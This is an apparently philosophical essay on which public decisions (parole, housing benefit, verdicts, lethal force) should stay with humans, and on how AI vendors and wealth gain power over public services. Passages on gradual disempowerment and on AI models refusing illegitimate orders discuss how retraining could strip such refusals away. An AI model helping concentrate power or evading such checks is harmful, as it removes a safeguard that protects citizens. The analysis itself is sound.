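*Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (Tamez and Symons, 2026) uses "dignity" in a different sense. It distinguishes the intrinsic dignity of every human being, which technology cannot reduce, from the social dignity of a role, which can rise and fall. In one example, a stranger spits near a judge's feet while she is walking to lunch. He has insulted her but not her office, because he doesn't know she is a judge and she isn't acting as one.

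They argue that a judge's standing depends on giving reasons for her decisions and exercising her own judgement. If she relies on a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, she gives up part of what earns her that standing. When the public stops respecting judges, people who lose their cases become less willing to accept the decisions, which damages the legal system. So AI should assist judges, explain its suggestions and leave the final decision to them.

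This argument is mainly about an institution, and it is better at explaining how judges should use AI than why judges must be human. Tamez and Symons themselves say it might be good for some social roles to lose dignity. They also consider the objection that fairer sentences and fewer people in prison would be worth some loss of judicial status. They answer that the tools' benefits are not yet large enough to justify that loss, and that sentencing should not become mostly a question of risk. The first part of that answer no longer holds once the system makes a third fewer mistakes than the panel. A prisoner would have good reason to be angry if the board told her it was keeping her in prison to preserve its reputation.

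A further difficulty with the emphasis on reasons is that juries give none, yet people accept their verdicts. The Australian appeal judge Kristina Stern makes this point in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, responding to the philosopher's argument that the rule of law depends on rational autonomy, reciprocity and accountability, which he says algorithms cannot supply. She suggests that the real problem with automated decisions may therefore be the absence of the human and moral setting people associate with justice, rather than the lack of an explanation. Tamez and Symons reply in effect that a jury's privacy is different, because people trust the procedure and know who was responsible. That is fair, but it moves the argument from reasons to trust, and trust depends on the court. Stern also notes that AI may compare better with judges where politicians have captured the courts.

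### Judges who could be defendants

The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for the reason in the relationship between the person judging and the person judged. A juror who convicts a defendant of theft could one day face the same charge before other jurors. Their argument comes down to this:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement, because only then is judgement a form of self-rule.
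2. An AI judge will never stand trial or go to prison.
3. So people should keep judging, even if machines become better at it by every measure of results.

They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The criminal jury is the clearest case, because its members return to ordinary life under the law they have just applied.

The first premise is too vague to apply to a parole panel. Almost any citizen can serve if the law only has to apply equally to everyone, but most panel members probably don't qualify if they must have a real chance of going to prison. Similarly, a caseworker who owns her home may never need housing benefit. The stricter reading would favour putting former prisoners and former claimants on panels, which few defenders of human judgement propose.

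Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might serve in another way. On this view, society needs reversibility while judges are human, perhaps because people with power over others are tempted to be careless or cruel when they have nothing to fear. A machine may not have that temptation. Reversibility could also apply to the legislators who choose the parole system's rules instead of to the judge. If they were liable to face the system themselves, that would preserve some self-rule even though no person decided the individual case.

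Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that reversibility makes mercy possible. They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A program can be set to release some prisoners early, but whether that counts as mercy depends on what mercy is. If mercy means that someone entitled to punish chooses not to, then its value depends partly on who gives it, as with an honour, and a program cannot give it on anyone's behalf.

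If so, the board could let the system decide and allow the panel to release prisoners the system had refused, but not to refuse anyone it had released. The number of wrongful refusals could then only fall from 60, though the number of wrongful releases could rise from 40. People could still show mercy without having to decide all 1,000 cases, and the panel's lower accuracy would not keep anyone in prison.

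### Choices without a right answer

Some decisions may have no correct answer for a system to find. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) builds on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose the council can afford either to repair 40 damp flats or to open a night shelter with 40 beds, and after long discussion neither seems better. They might be equally good. But then a small improvement to one should settle the matter, and if the builder offers to repair a 41st flat for nothing, the councillors may still be torn. In steps:

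1. The repairs are neither better nor worse than the shelter.
2. Repairing 41 flats is better than repairing 40.
3. Repairing 41 flats is still not better than the shelter.
4. If the original options had been equally good, repairing 41 flats would have been better than the shelter.
5. So the original options were not equally good either.

Knowing more about damp or homelessness might not settle the councillors' choice. Chang gives the example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone, having tried both. This person knows everything relevant, but adding cream to the pie may still not decide it for her.

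Goodman then argues that machine learning trains a system to improve a single number. A single number cannot represent options on a par, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Reasons don't settle a choice between such options, but Chang thinks a person can commit to one and so create a reason for it. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve these choices. His main example is choosing between definitions of fairness for a hiring algorithm, which is much like the council's choice between equal scrutiny of groups and equal protection for entitled individuals.

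The mathematical point proves less than Goodman wants. A system could give each option a range instead of a number, say 60 to 80 for the repairs and 55 to 85 for the shelter. A 41st flat might raise the first range to 61 to 81, but the two would still overlap, so the system could detect that neither option was ahead and return the choice to the council. The point about commitment is stronger. If the council lets software pick, or tosses a coin, it gets a result but has not decided what kind of city it wants to be. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Bruce Schneier (2025) argues for a similar division of labour, in which people settle conflicts between values, while machines apply the resulting rules and send back the hard cases.

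This argument also has an unusual advantage in the parole example. When two options are on a par, neither is a mistake, so giving the choice to a person adds no wrong decisions. But these cases are hard to recognise. Suppose the system sends 200 of the 1,000 cases to the panel, and 100 of them have no right answer. In the other 100, the panel's higher error rate would lead to about six more mistakes than the system would make. Most parole cases probably have a right answer once somebody has decided how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a wrongful release. Goodman's argument therefore mainly supports leaving that comparison to people.

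### Killing in war

Many people who accept AI in other roles object to letting it kill. In National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026), written during a dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, the theologian Andrew Walker argues from the Christian just war tradition. He holds that killing in war can be just only when someone is morally responsible for meeting the conditions that justify it. He also holds that an enemy soldier is a person, not an entry in a dataset, so killing him is an act within a moral relationship. Since a machine can neither take responsibility nor stand in that relationship, Walker concludes that a human must authorise each use of lethal force, although AI may find targets and analyse intelligence.

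Walker also thinks that the psychological burden of killing restrains soldiers and helps make wars less frequent. This is a claim about consequences, and it could be true. A government might well go to war more readily if it could kill thousands of people without any of its own citizens having to decide to kill. But the burden also injures the soldiers who carry it, as Walker recognises when he mentions the moral injury suffered by drone operators.

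The premise about responsibility is less decisive. A commander who orders an artillery barrage doesn't pick each person it kills, but she is still responsible for their deaths. She could also be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, if she knew where it would operate and what it would attack. The less she can foresee what it will attack, the less meaningful her responsibility becomes. The argument is therefore strong against a weapon that hunts for people across a city for a week, but weak against one that shoots down incoming missiles over the sea.

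Accuracy raises the same problem here as in parole. If human authorisation meant that 15 civilians died where an autonomous weapon would have killed 10, the families of the other five could ask who benefited from the human decision. But the case for human control is stronger in war than in parole because the target cannot appeal, nobody can reverse the decision, and tests on a calm range may reveal little about how a weapon will perform in battle. These reasons are partly about error, which this comparison sets aside, but a government making real decisions cannot ignore it. The stakes support this argument more than the others for reserving individual decisions for humans, though it does not rule out every automatic defence.

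### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that such a right has a general basis. He points out that people are involved in every machine decision because they design the system and choose its data. The right would therefore add nothing unless it meant human judgement after the machine has classified someone, and its defenders have to explain why human involvement matters so much more at that point than earlier.

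Huq considers four kinds of justification for a right to a human decision. People might be more accurate overall, though he thinks the evidence often favours machines on tasks that both can do. The individual might have an interest in taking part and giving reasons. The state might have a duty to reason about each case individually. Or machine decisions might harm society at large. He finds that none of these supports a general right. He distrusts appeals to dignity that come without a fuller theory, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court justices' opinions. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", designed to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

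Huq's case is strong because worse human decisions harm people. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. He also cites a study of domestic violence cases, which estimated that using machine predictions at arraignment could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%. Other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence this well, but if the estimate is even half correct, a right to a human decision would lead to more people being attacked.

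Moor likewise holds that computers should decide whenever this would better serve human values. Langford (2020) asks human rights critics of automation to weigh machine failures against human ones. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may in time demand AI ones. By contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that flaws in human decisions don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their warning is useful when somebody claims that a system is better, but it has less force when, as in the parole example, the system has already been shown to make fewer wrong decisions by a standard that includes those considerations.

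Huq seems right that there is no general right to a human decision. But we should not expect one if each social good has its own criterion, because an argument for human judgement that fails for housing benefit can still succeed for honours, verdicts or lethal force. Huq's own limits on machine decisions depend mainly on what the technology can do. In 2020, he thought machines suited high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, which excluded many civil and criminal trials. That boundary will move as AI systems improve, so people who want to keep juries will need a reason that does not depend on the technology's limits.

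### Deciding, answering and hearing

A tenant who asks for a human to deal with her case might want any of three things. She might want a person to decide the outcome using their own judgement. She might want a person to answer for the decision by explaining it, correcting it and facing some consequence if it was careless. Or she might want a hearing, where she can offer facts and reasons to someone or something that can change the result.

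Existing institutions separate being heard, having a person decide, and having someone answer for the decision. Jurors decide after hearing the defendant, but they don't have to answer for their verdict. A government minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. A school lottery has an official who answers for it, but no one chooses which child gets a place or listens to the parents.

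A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada shows how all three can appear to be present when they are not. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and either signs it or, if she disagrees, revises it, in which case the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant has had a hearing and the referee's name is on the ruling, but in five minutes the referee may do little more than answer for the tool's decision.

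The arguments support different demands:

| Argument | A person decides | A person answers | The subject gets a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giver is part of the good | Yes, for honours, votes and perhaps verdicts | No | No |
| Respect for the person judged (Susienka) | Only if endorsing a system's decision is not enough | Yes | Partly, since the decider must understand her situation |
| The standing of the judge (Tamez and Symons) | Yes, in court | Yes, by giving reasons | Yes, so that she can challenge the reasons |
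| Judges who could be defendants (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Yes, most clearly for juries | No | Only indirectly, through mercy |
| Choices on a par (Goodman) | Yes, about values and standards | No | No |
| Lethal force (Walker) | Yes, for killing people | Yes | No |

The demand for a hearing has the widest support outside these arguments because it also reduces mistakes. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor mostly needed a way to get the wrong information corrected, and a system that could take her evidence and check it might have done that too, so her case doesn't show that a person should have decided from the start. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for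 an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right does not by itself require a person to make the original decision.

A system can handle a tenant's report that her former partner has moved out, because the benefit rules already cover that fact. It is harder for a system to handle a tenant who admits that she broke a rule and asks for an exception. Someone must have the authority to grant that exception and to answer for it to the next tenant who asks. The council could give software this authority within published limits, but a request outside those limits may require the council to reconsider what the rule is for. Goodman's argument is a good reason for the council to keep that judgement for itself.

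For housing benefit, then, the tenant has a stronger claim to a hearing and to an official who answers for the result than to a decision made by a person. Speaking by telephone for 15 minutes with each of the 650 tenants in the earlier example before any payment stopped would take one caseworker about 163 hours, or roughly four weeks. The council could make these calls and still let the software decide the rest.

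## Check who gains power when the decision is handed over

When the council lets software stop payments, somebody gains power over its tenants, and the council may not know who. In a democracy that power should come from the voters, and a caseworker exercises only a small part of it on their behalf. The council hired her on merit, her manager can overrule her, and voters can replace the councillors who employ them both.

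Before signing a contract, the council could write down who holds each part of her power now and who would hold it afterwards. If nobody has read the contract carefully, the list might look like this:

| | With caseworkers | With the vendor's software |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding one tenant's case | The caseworker | The software, at its current settings |
| Deciding how strict to be | The council and its managers | The vendor's engineers, who set the threshold |
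| Finding out why a payment stopped | The manager, who can ask | The vendor, which keeps the records |
| Changing the rules | The council | The council, once it has agreed a price with the vendor |
| Ending the arrangement | The council | The council in law, but it no longer has the caseworkers to take over |

The vendor did not have to persuade any voters to get these powers. Its power may also be larger than it appears in any one city. Suppose 40 cities of the same size use the software, and an update raises the share of entitled tenants it wrongly flags from 5% to 6%. The software would then wrongly flag 98 more tenants in this city and about 3,900 more across all 40.

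### Three ways to turn money into power

Owning the system that makes the decisions is one of three ways wealth could come to dominate other spheres through AI. The owner does not need to win arguments in those spheres, because the system's settings shape the results.

Wealthy people can also buy better advocates and advisers. A landlord with 1,000 flats might pay for an AI system that has read every rent tribunal decision and can prepare his case overnight, while his tenant types her questions into a free app. The tribunal's members still decide, and may do so honestly, but money has affected who wins.

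The third way is to replace people who might refuse. A mayor who wants to cut off rent money in a district that voted against her needs caseworkers to do it, and some would say no or call a newspaper. If software stops the payments, she needs only the few people who can change its settings.

### Digital expertise as a dominant good

Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, explain how a company could gain illegitimate power without breaking any law. Walzer was writing in the early 1980s, so they add a sphere of the digital to his list. Its main good is digital products and expertise, and its criterion is a form of merit. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

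1. Large technology companies hold a great deal of this good, and they earned much of it by making products that work.
2. Hospitals, schools and farms are digitalising, so they all want digital expertise, and it becomes a dominant good.
3. The companies can therefore convert their success into influence over health, education and farming.
4. Authority in those spheres should come from other things, such as medical knowledge in a hospital, and companies do not answer to the public as public bodies do.
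5. So their influence there is illegitimate, even if their original success was not.

Stevens and colleagues call this kind of conversion a sphere transgression. They concede that the first step is generous to the companies, and mention unlawful data practices and the buying up of smaller competitors in a footnote. But even if the companies had earned all of their success, being good at software would not qualify them to run a school.

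Stevens and colleagues think the usual criticisms of these companies miss this. A company can obey every data protection law and still change how a hospital works. Critics of market power can explain why a hospital gets stuck with a supplier, but hospitals also seek out these companies because the companies can build things that hospitals cannot. Digitalisation can also change a profession when nobody is selling anything. Digital patient records, for example, changed what information doctors had to collect. Sharon (2021) adds in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* that people involved in these health partnerships justify them by many values besides profit. Critics overlook those values if they only ask whether the market has invaded medicine.

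A further worry, separate from who holds power, is that digital technology introduces its own values, chiefly efficiency, standardisation and control. Rannisto and Lehtiniemi (2026), in *AI Redefining Societies*, describe tools that predict risk in social work. Such a tool treats a client as a set of features and relies on the assumption that people with similar pasts will have similar futures, whereas a social worker talks to the client and allows that he may change. This complaint is reasonable, but it could also apply to a tool that the council wrote itself.

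### Apple, Google and contact tracing

Sharon's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health workers trace contacts by asking infected people who they have been near, then warning those contacts. In early 2020, many governments wanted phone apps to do part of this work. Phones close to each other would exchange random codes by Bluetooth, and an app would warn anyone whose phone had been near an infected person's.

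Governments had to choose between two designs. In a centralised system, the app sends the codes it has collected to a database run by a public authority, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the codes stay on the phones, and each phone does the matching itself. Most privacy advocates wanted a decentralised system because a government could misuse a central record of who had met whom. Some public health experts wanted a centralised one because an authority with all the data could notice clusters of infection and hold back pointless warnings, such as those triggered when Bluetooth picked up a phone up to 30 metres away or on the other side of a wall.

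In April 2020, Apple and Google announced an interface that would let apps on their phones exchange these codes, but only if the apps were decentralised. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) reports that French officials, who were building a centralised system, asked for a way round this, and the companies refused. A Latvian official described running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* (Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2025) reports that Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom had to redesign their centralised apps to use the interface. Ministers from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Portugal complained in a letter about companies "imposing technical standards", without naming Apple or Google (*Five EU states criticize Apple and Google 'imposing technical standards'*, iMore).

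The companies also kept control after the launch. *Dissecting contact tracing apps in the Android platform* notes that only apps from official public health agencies could use the interface. That was a sensible way to keep advertisers out, but *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* points out that the companies decided which apps qualified and how long the interface would operate in each region.

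The companies may well have chosen the better design. The European Data Protection Supervisor backed their interface, and the European Parliament had called for decentralised apps. But the choice between more privacy and better information about an epidemic is political, and it is harder to defend two companies making it for several countries by refusing to support one of the options. France still went ahead with its own app, but at the risk that it would work less well.

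Sharon also thinks that medical expertise was lost. Human tracers, unlike an app notification, find out whether somebody in quarantine has food at home and who can look after her children, and they try to win enough trust for her to follow their advice. But a government could have kept its tracers and used the app as well, and Sharon accepts that the app can be useful.

### Keeping a record of transgressions

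In April 2022, Sharon's team at Radboud University in the Netherlands launched a public website, Sphere Transgression Watch, to record how often such things happen. Its timeline shows large technology companies moving into one sphere after another, and visitors can click on a sphere to see examples. Radboud University's *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies* lists nine companies: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and the genetic testing company 23andMe. Fahimi, Falk and colleagues, who made the site, give the number as eight in *In/visibilities in Data Studies*.

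No public register of these projects existed, so the team collected newspaper articles, blogs and pages from company websites. Outsiders can propose additions through a form. These sources can show that a project exists, and the archive is useful for finding out what a company such as Amazon has been doing in medicine. But companies publicise launches more eagerly than failures. The team also works mainly on health, according to Sphere Transgression Watch's *Contact us*, so a long list of health projects could partly reflect where people looked.

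The website records where companies are active better than it shows how much power they have. A free tool for teachers and an interface that constrains national health policy might each be one entry. The makers asked themselves whether some initiatives mattered more than others. Fahimi and colleagues describe how they picked red, black and white for the design because those colours suggest risk, and they are open about wanting to alarm people. But iHub, the research centre that built the website, says on its project page, *Sphere Transgression Watch*, that transgressions "may be beneficial". Sharon told an audience in Amsterdam that a transgression should serve as a "red flag" for deeper investigation, according to the UvA Institute for Advanced Study. The council could use the archive this way, to find out what else a bidder does before asking harder questions about its contract.

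### A sphere or a layer

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology might run through every sphere rather than be a sphere with its own good, which would be a difficulty for their theory. They don't settle the question, but they defend the digital sphere as a useful way of seeing risks.

The layer seems the more accurate picture, and writing is a useful comparison. Medieval kings relied on clergy to run their governments because the clergy could write. Priests, merchants and judges all needed writing, so it was not a separate sphere, but it still gave the clergy influence over matters that had nothing to do with religion. A good can be dominant without having a sphere of its own, as long as it is scarce, held by few people, and necessary for getting other things.

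If we give up the idea of a digital sphere, we can no longer recognise a transgression just by noticing that a software company has entered a hospital, since every hospital has suppliers. An electricity company could close the wards by switching off the power, yet few people think it rules the hospital, because the law obliges it to keep supplying and it has no say in who gets treated. It is better to ask whether a supplier can influence who gets the good, or on what terms, and whether anyone can stop it. Apple and Google could influence the terms of contact tracing, while a company that sells a hospital its payroll software usually can't influence treatment.

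A second difficulty is that public bodies often invite technology companies in. In March 2020, the White House asked technology companies to join its pandemic task force meetings, and British officials invited several to present their ideas. California's governor said, "We need more Googles." *It Takes Two to Techno-Tango* (2022) calls the relationship between the EU and the two phone companies a "close embrace". Stevens and colleagues agree that public bodies' demand for these companies deserves as much scrutiny as what the companies supply.

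An invitation makes a difference, because an elected council that hires a company is using authority voters gave it, much as it does when it hires an architect. But voters only lent it that authority, so it has no right to give it away permanently. The council should be able to refuse the company's terms and to end the contract later, and residents should be able to find out what it agreed to. Sharon observes that years of budget cuts and outsourcing have left some governments unable to do the work themselves. A council in that position may sign freely and later find that it can't manage without the company.

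Digital technology sometimes serves the purposes of the institution that brings it in. Finnish prisons let inmates do data work for technology companies, and Rannisto and Lehtiniemi found that the prisons used this work for their own aims, such as rehabilitation. They also describe a recommendation algorithm that Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, is developing to give its audience variety and some control over their data. These examples don't rule out companies gaining power this way, but they are reasons not to treat every new digital project as an invasion.

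### When the owner applies the right criterion

If the vendor's software considers only need and almost never makes a mistake, tenants get what they are due, and it is not obvious what they could still complain about.

Walzer discusses a similar case in *Spheres of Justice*. In the 1880s, the railway carriage manufacturer George Pullman built a town in Illinois for his workers. He owned the houses and the shops, and the company governed the town. The houses were decent, and nobody had to live there. Walzer still objected, because owning a town should not make anyone its ruler. In 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

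The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Pullman dominated his tenants even when he treated them well, because he could interfere in their lives without having to answer to them. In the same way, if the vendor can change the threshold without asking, every tenant's rent depends on the vendor continuing to behave well. Councillors who cannot replace the vendor may also stop criticising it, and a tenant would never learn why nobody took up her complaint.

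This objection can easily rule out too much, since everyone depends on people who could harm them, from bus drivers to pharmacists. We accept this because other people can check what they do and remove them. Software that applies the right criterion removes the harm to tenants. The owner's power over them is tolerable to the extent that the council can inspect the settings, reverse a change before anyone loses their home, and switch to another supplier. If the council can do all of this easily, little domination remains, but if it can do none of it, even perfect software leaves the tenants in Pullman's position.

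### Buying judgement directly

Until now, a rich person who wanted good judgement has had to find people who have it, pay them and persuade them to stay, and they may still leave or reveal what they know. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI which replaces labour would change this. The more work a data centre can do, the less its owner needs other people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do nearly all the work people do, and "capital" includes factories, software and data centres as well as money.

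He worries less about some people being richer than others than about society having less reason to care about people in general once it no longer needs their work. He also thinks those who already have power would become more effective and harder to remove. A state that needs healthy, educated workers has a selfish reason to pay for hospitals and schools. If it no longer needed those workers, hospitals and schools would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

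Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI takes over one role after another, people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever seizes power. Competition would make it hard for any single country or company to hold back.

Both arguments depend on AI replacing most human work rather than just helping with it. Wealth may also change more than either argument assumes. If anyone with money could buy excellent judgement, judgement would no longer be scarce, and the advantage would move to whoever controlled whatever became scarce next, such as land, electricity or government permits. Those people might not be today's billionaires. Walzer's concern would remain, though, because a different good would become dominant.

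Walzer did not write his list of blocked exchanges with this problem in mind, and the list does not quite cover it. A society can forbid the sale of votes and verdicts, but the landlord with the tireless AI lawyer buys persuasion instead, which is supposed to decide political and legal arguments.

### Officials who can refuse

The mayor who wanted to punish a hostile district had a problem of numbers. Suppose 200 caseworkers each have a 2% chance of refusing her order or reporting it, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

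1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

If the same order needs only five administrators, the chance is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%.

Real officials do not decide independently. Frightened officials may all obey, though one brave refusal can also encourage others to refuse. A single refusal may not stop the order, since the mayor can give the file to somebody else, but she would have to take more risks and more people would know about the order.

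OpenAI committed in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic points out that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI might remove a check. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier or employee might, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

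Such refusals could help, but copies of one model tend to make the same decision, unlike 200 separate people. If the model is 90% likely to recognise the mayor's order as illegitimate, there is roughly a 90% chance that every copy refuses and a 10% chance that none does, which is almost as good a safeguard as the 200 caseworkers. If the model is only 2% likely to recognise it, adding copies barely raises the chance of a refusal. Anyone who can retrain the model can also train it not to refuse, which is harder to do with a caseworker. Putting the refusal in the developer's rules also gives the developer a say over what elected governments may do, as the contact-tracing officials described.

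Officials also sometimes refuse lawful orders that they should carry out. In 2015, a county clerk in Kentucky stopped issuing marriage licences because she did not want to give them to same-sex couples. Refusal protects people only when officials refuse the right things, and a government that can't get lawful orders carried out can't do much for its citizens.

### Why wealth might lose some of its advantage

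Cheap AI advice could weaken the advantage of wealth in the rent tribunal. Suppose, crudely, that when a case is evenly balanced on its merits, each side's chance of winning depends on the quality of its advocacy:

tenant's chance = T / (T + L)

T is the quality of the tenant's case preparation and L is the quality of the landlord's. Without AI, the tenant might manage 1 and the landlord's solicitor 4, so she wins 20% of the time. If a free app raises her to 6 and the landlord's better system raises him only to 8, she wins about 43% of the time. But if he can keep improving his preparation by buying more computing and reaches 60, her chance falls to 9%, even though her own preparation is six times as good as before.

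The reply therefore works where advice soon becomes good enough, as it probably does in a dispute over a few hundred pounds of rent. It works less well in lobbying or complicated litigation, where a company can always look for one more argument. Managing money raises the same question. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned especially high returns between 1980 and 2010, because they could hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. AI might give a small saver an equally good manager, but it would not give her access to investments that only accept large sums.

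Open models would spread control more directly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so a council can run it on its own computers, and no company can switch it off or change its threshold. The council would still need staff who understood it. But an open model makes the problem of refusals worse, because the mayor could have it retrained to do as she says.

The remaining reply is that wealth can sway human officials too. Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby* describes a database of 2,977 lobbying actions by technology companies between 2019 and 2025, across 11 countries and the European Union. The tactics it covers include the "revolving door" between companies and government. A count of lobbying actions doesn't show how many succeeded, but companies presumably wouldn't keep paying for them if officials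 never listened. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee that wealth won't influence decisions, but it matters how many people a lobbyist would have to win over. The official who sets the threshold affects cases across the whole city, so winning over that official gives a lobbyist far more influence than winning over a caseworker, who handles only their own files.

### The state as owner

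The council could solve its problem with the vendor by owning the software, but Walzer feared political power as much as money. He listed blocked uses of power as well as blocked exchanges. For example, officials may not sell their decisions, favour their own families or use criminal punishment to repress their opponents. A council that controls the benefit software, the rent tribunal's records and the school admissions system could do some of these things very efficiently.

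Privacy advocates wanted decentralised contact-tracing apps because they feared what governments might do with a central database, and Apple and Google's refusal made such databases harder to build. The companies were exercising power they had no democratic claim to, but they were also protecting citizens from their governments. Walzer's theory is compatible with both descriptions, and it gives a reason to want a legislature or a court to set the limit on governments rather than leaving that to the companies.

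### Contracts, ownership and the right to refuse

The council needs a better contract to address most of its problems with the vendor. Sharon suggests setting conditions in law, professional practice and oversight before a company enters a sphere. For the housing software, the council should set the threshold itself, approve updates only after a new test of each one, and have full access to the records. It should also keep enough trained caseworkers to run the service for a few months if the contract ends. If the council leaves the cost of keeping them out of its comparison, it will underestimate what the software costs.

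The contract should also specify who owns what the vendor learns from the city's files. Kraaijeveld and Sharon warn about "paying twice", when a public body supplies the data to train a product and then has to buy the product. During the pandemic, the British National Health Service gave several companies data to train models in exchange for analysis, and the original terms gave the companies the rights to those models.

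Public ownership makes most sense where leaving a vendor would be very expensive. Riemens's *Thinking beyond privacy* reports that Sharon wants "digitalization without marketization". A group of cities could share the cost of an open system and appoint an independent board to run it, so that no single mayor controlled the settings. Who owns capital after AGI is a much larger problem, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution. It matters whether a proposal gives people control as well as income. A monthly cheque would help a tenant pay her rent but would give her no say over the company whose software assesses her.

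The council should forbid some exchanges, such as paying the vendor for each claim the software closes or letting landlords buy influence over which tenants it flags. A ban is less useful when a landlord has a better advocate, because he has a right to prepare his case. The tribunal could instead limit both sides to ten pages and give every tenant a capable AI adviser at public expense.

The council could adopt any of these remedies and still let software decide every housing benefit claim. The case for human judgement is strongest where a ruler could use the system against many people at once. The council might let the software settle ordinary cases but require two officials to sign off before it stops more than 50 payments in a week, or before anyone changes the threshold. Decisions made by police, prosecutors and soldiers need stronger safeguards of this kind, because the people making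 them can use force.

These officials' job security would also matter. If the council kept 20 caseworkers, each with a 2% chance of refusing the mayor's order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be only about 33%. If protection from dismissal raised each caseworker's chance of refusing to 10%, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 88%.

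## Choose how to reserve a decision and check that people really make it

Job protection makes it easier for a caseworker to refuse an order, but only in cases that are passed to her. The council still has to specify which decisions the software must pass to a person, when, and what that person has to do with them. It can do this in several ways, with very different costs.

### Five forms of reservation

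| Form | In the housing office | Reasons it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI | Caseworkers never see a score | The giver is part of the good, or the software's advice would settle the matter in practice |
| Ban on AI deciding alone | A person takes some part before a payment stops | Somebody has to answer for the result |
| Approval before effect | A caseworker reads the file and signs before the payment stops | People can catch the software's mistakes, take responsibility for each case, and refuse bad orders |
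| Appeal to a person | The payment stops, and a caseworker looks again if the tenant asks | The tenant has a claim to a hearing |
| People set the rules and software applies them | Councillors set the threshold and the exceptions | The choice is between values, or the vendor has too much control |

Only a ban on using AI prevents it from advising people on a decision as well as making the decision for them. A ban suits a literary prize, because the judges are supposed to choose the winner. In the housing office, a ban would also stop the software from finding tenants the city underpays.

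A ban on AI deciding alone is weaker than it sounds, because a manager who scrolls through 650 names and presses a button has taken part in the decision. Approval before effect is stricter because it requires someone to open each tenant's file before her money stops.

Reviewing appeals takes little time because most people don't appeal. Suppose the software stops all 650 payments from the earlier example, 490 of them wrongly, and one in five of the wrongly flagged tenants appeals. At 20 minutes each, these 98 appeals take about 33 hours. But even if every appeal succeeds, the other 392 wrongly flagged households still don't get their rent money.

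When people set the rules and software applies them, the cost hardly depends on the number of tenants. This directly addresses the vendor's power over the threshold, but it doesn't help a tenant whose circumstances nobody foresaw when setting the rules.

A reservation can also apply in only one direction, like the earlier rule that software may renew payments but not stop them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects. The council can repay a stopped payment later, but an eviction in the meantime is much harder to reverse, so the council should treat the stopped payment and the eviction as one decision.

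### Europe: the word "solely" and the duty to oversee

The best-known ban on AI deciding alone is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. A national parliament could therefore let councils stop housing benefit automatically, as long as it protected tenants in some other way.

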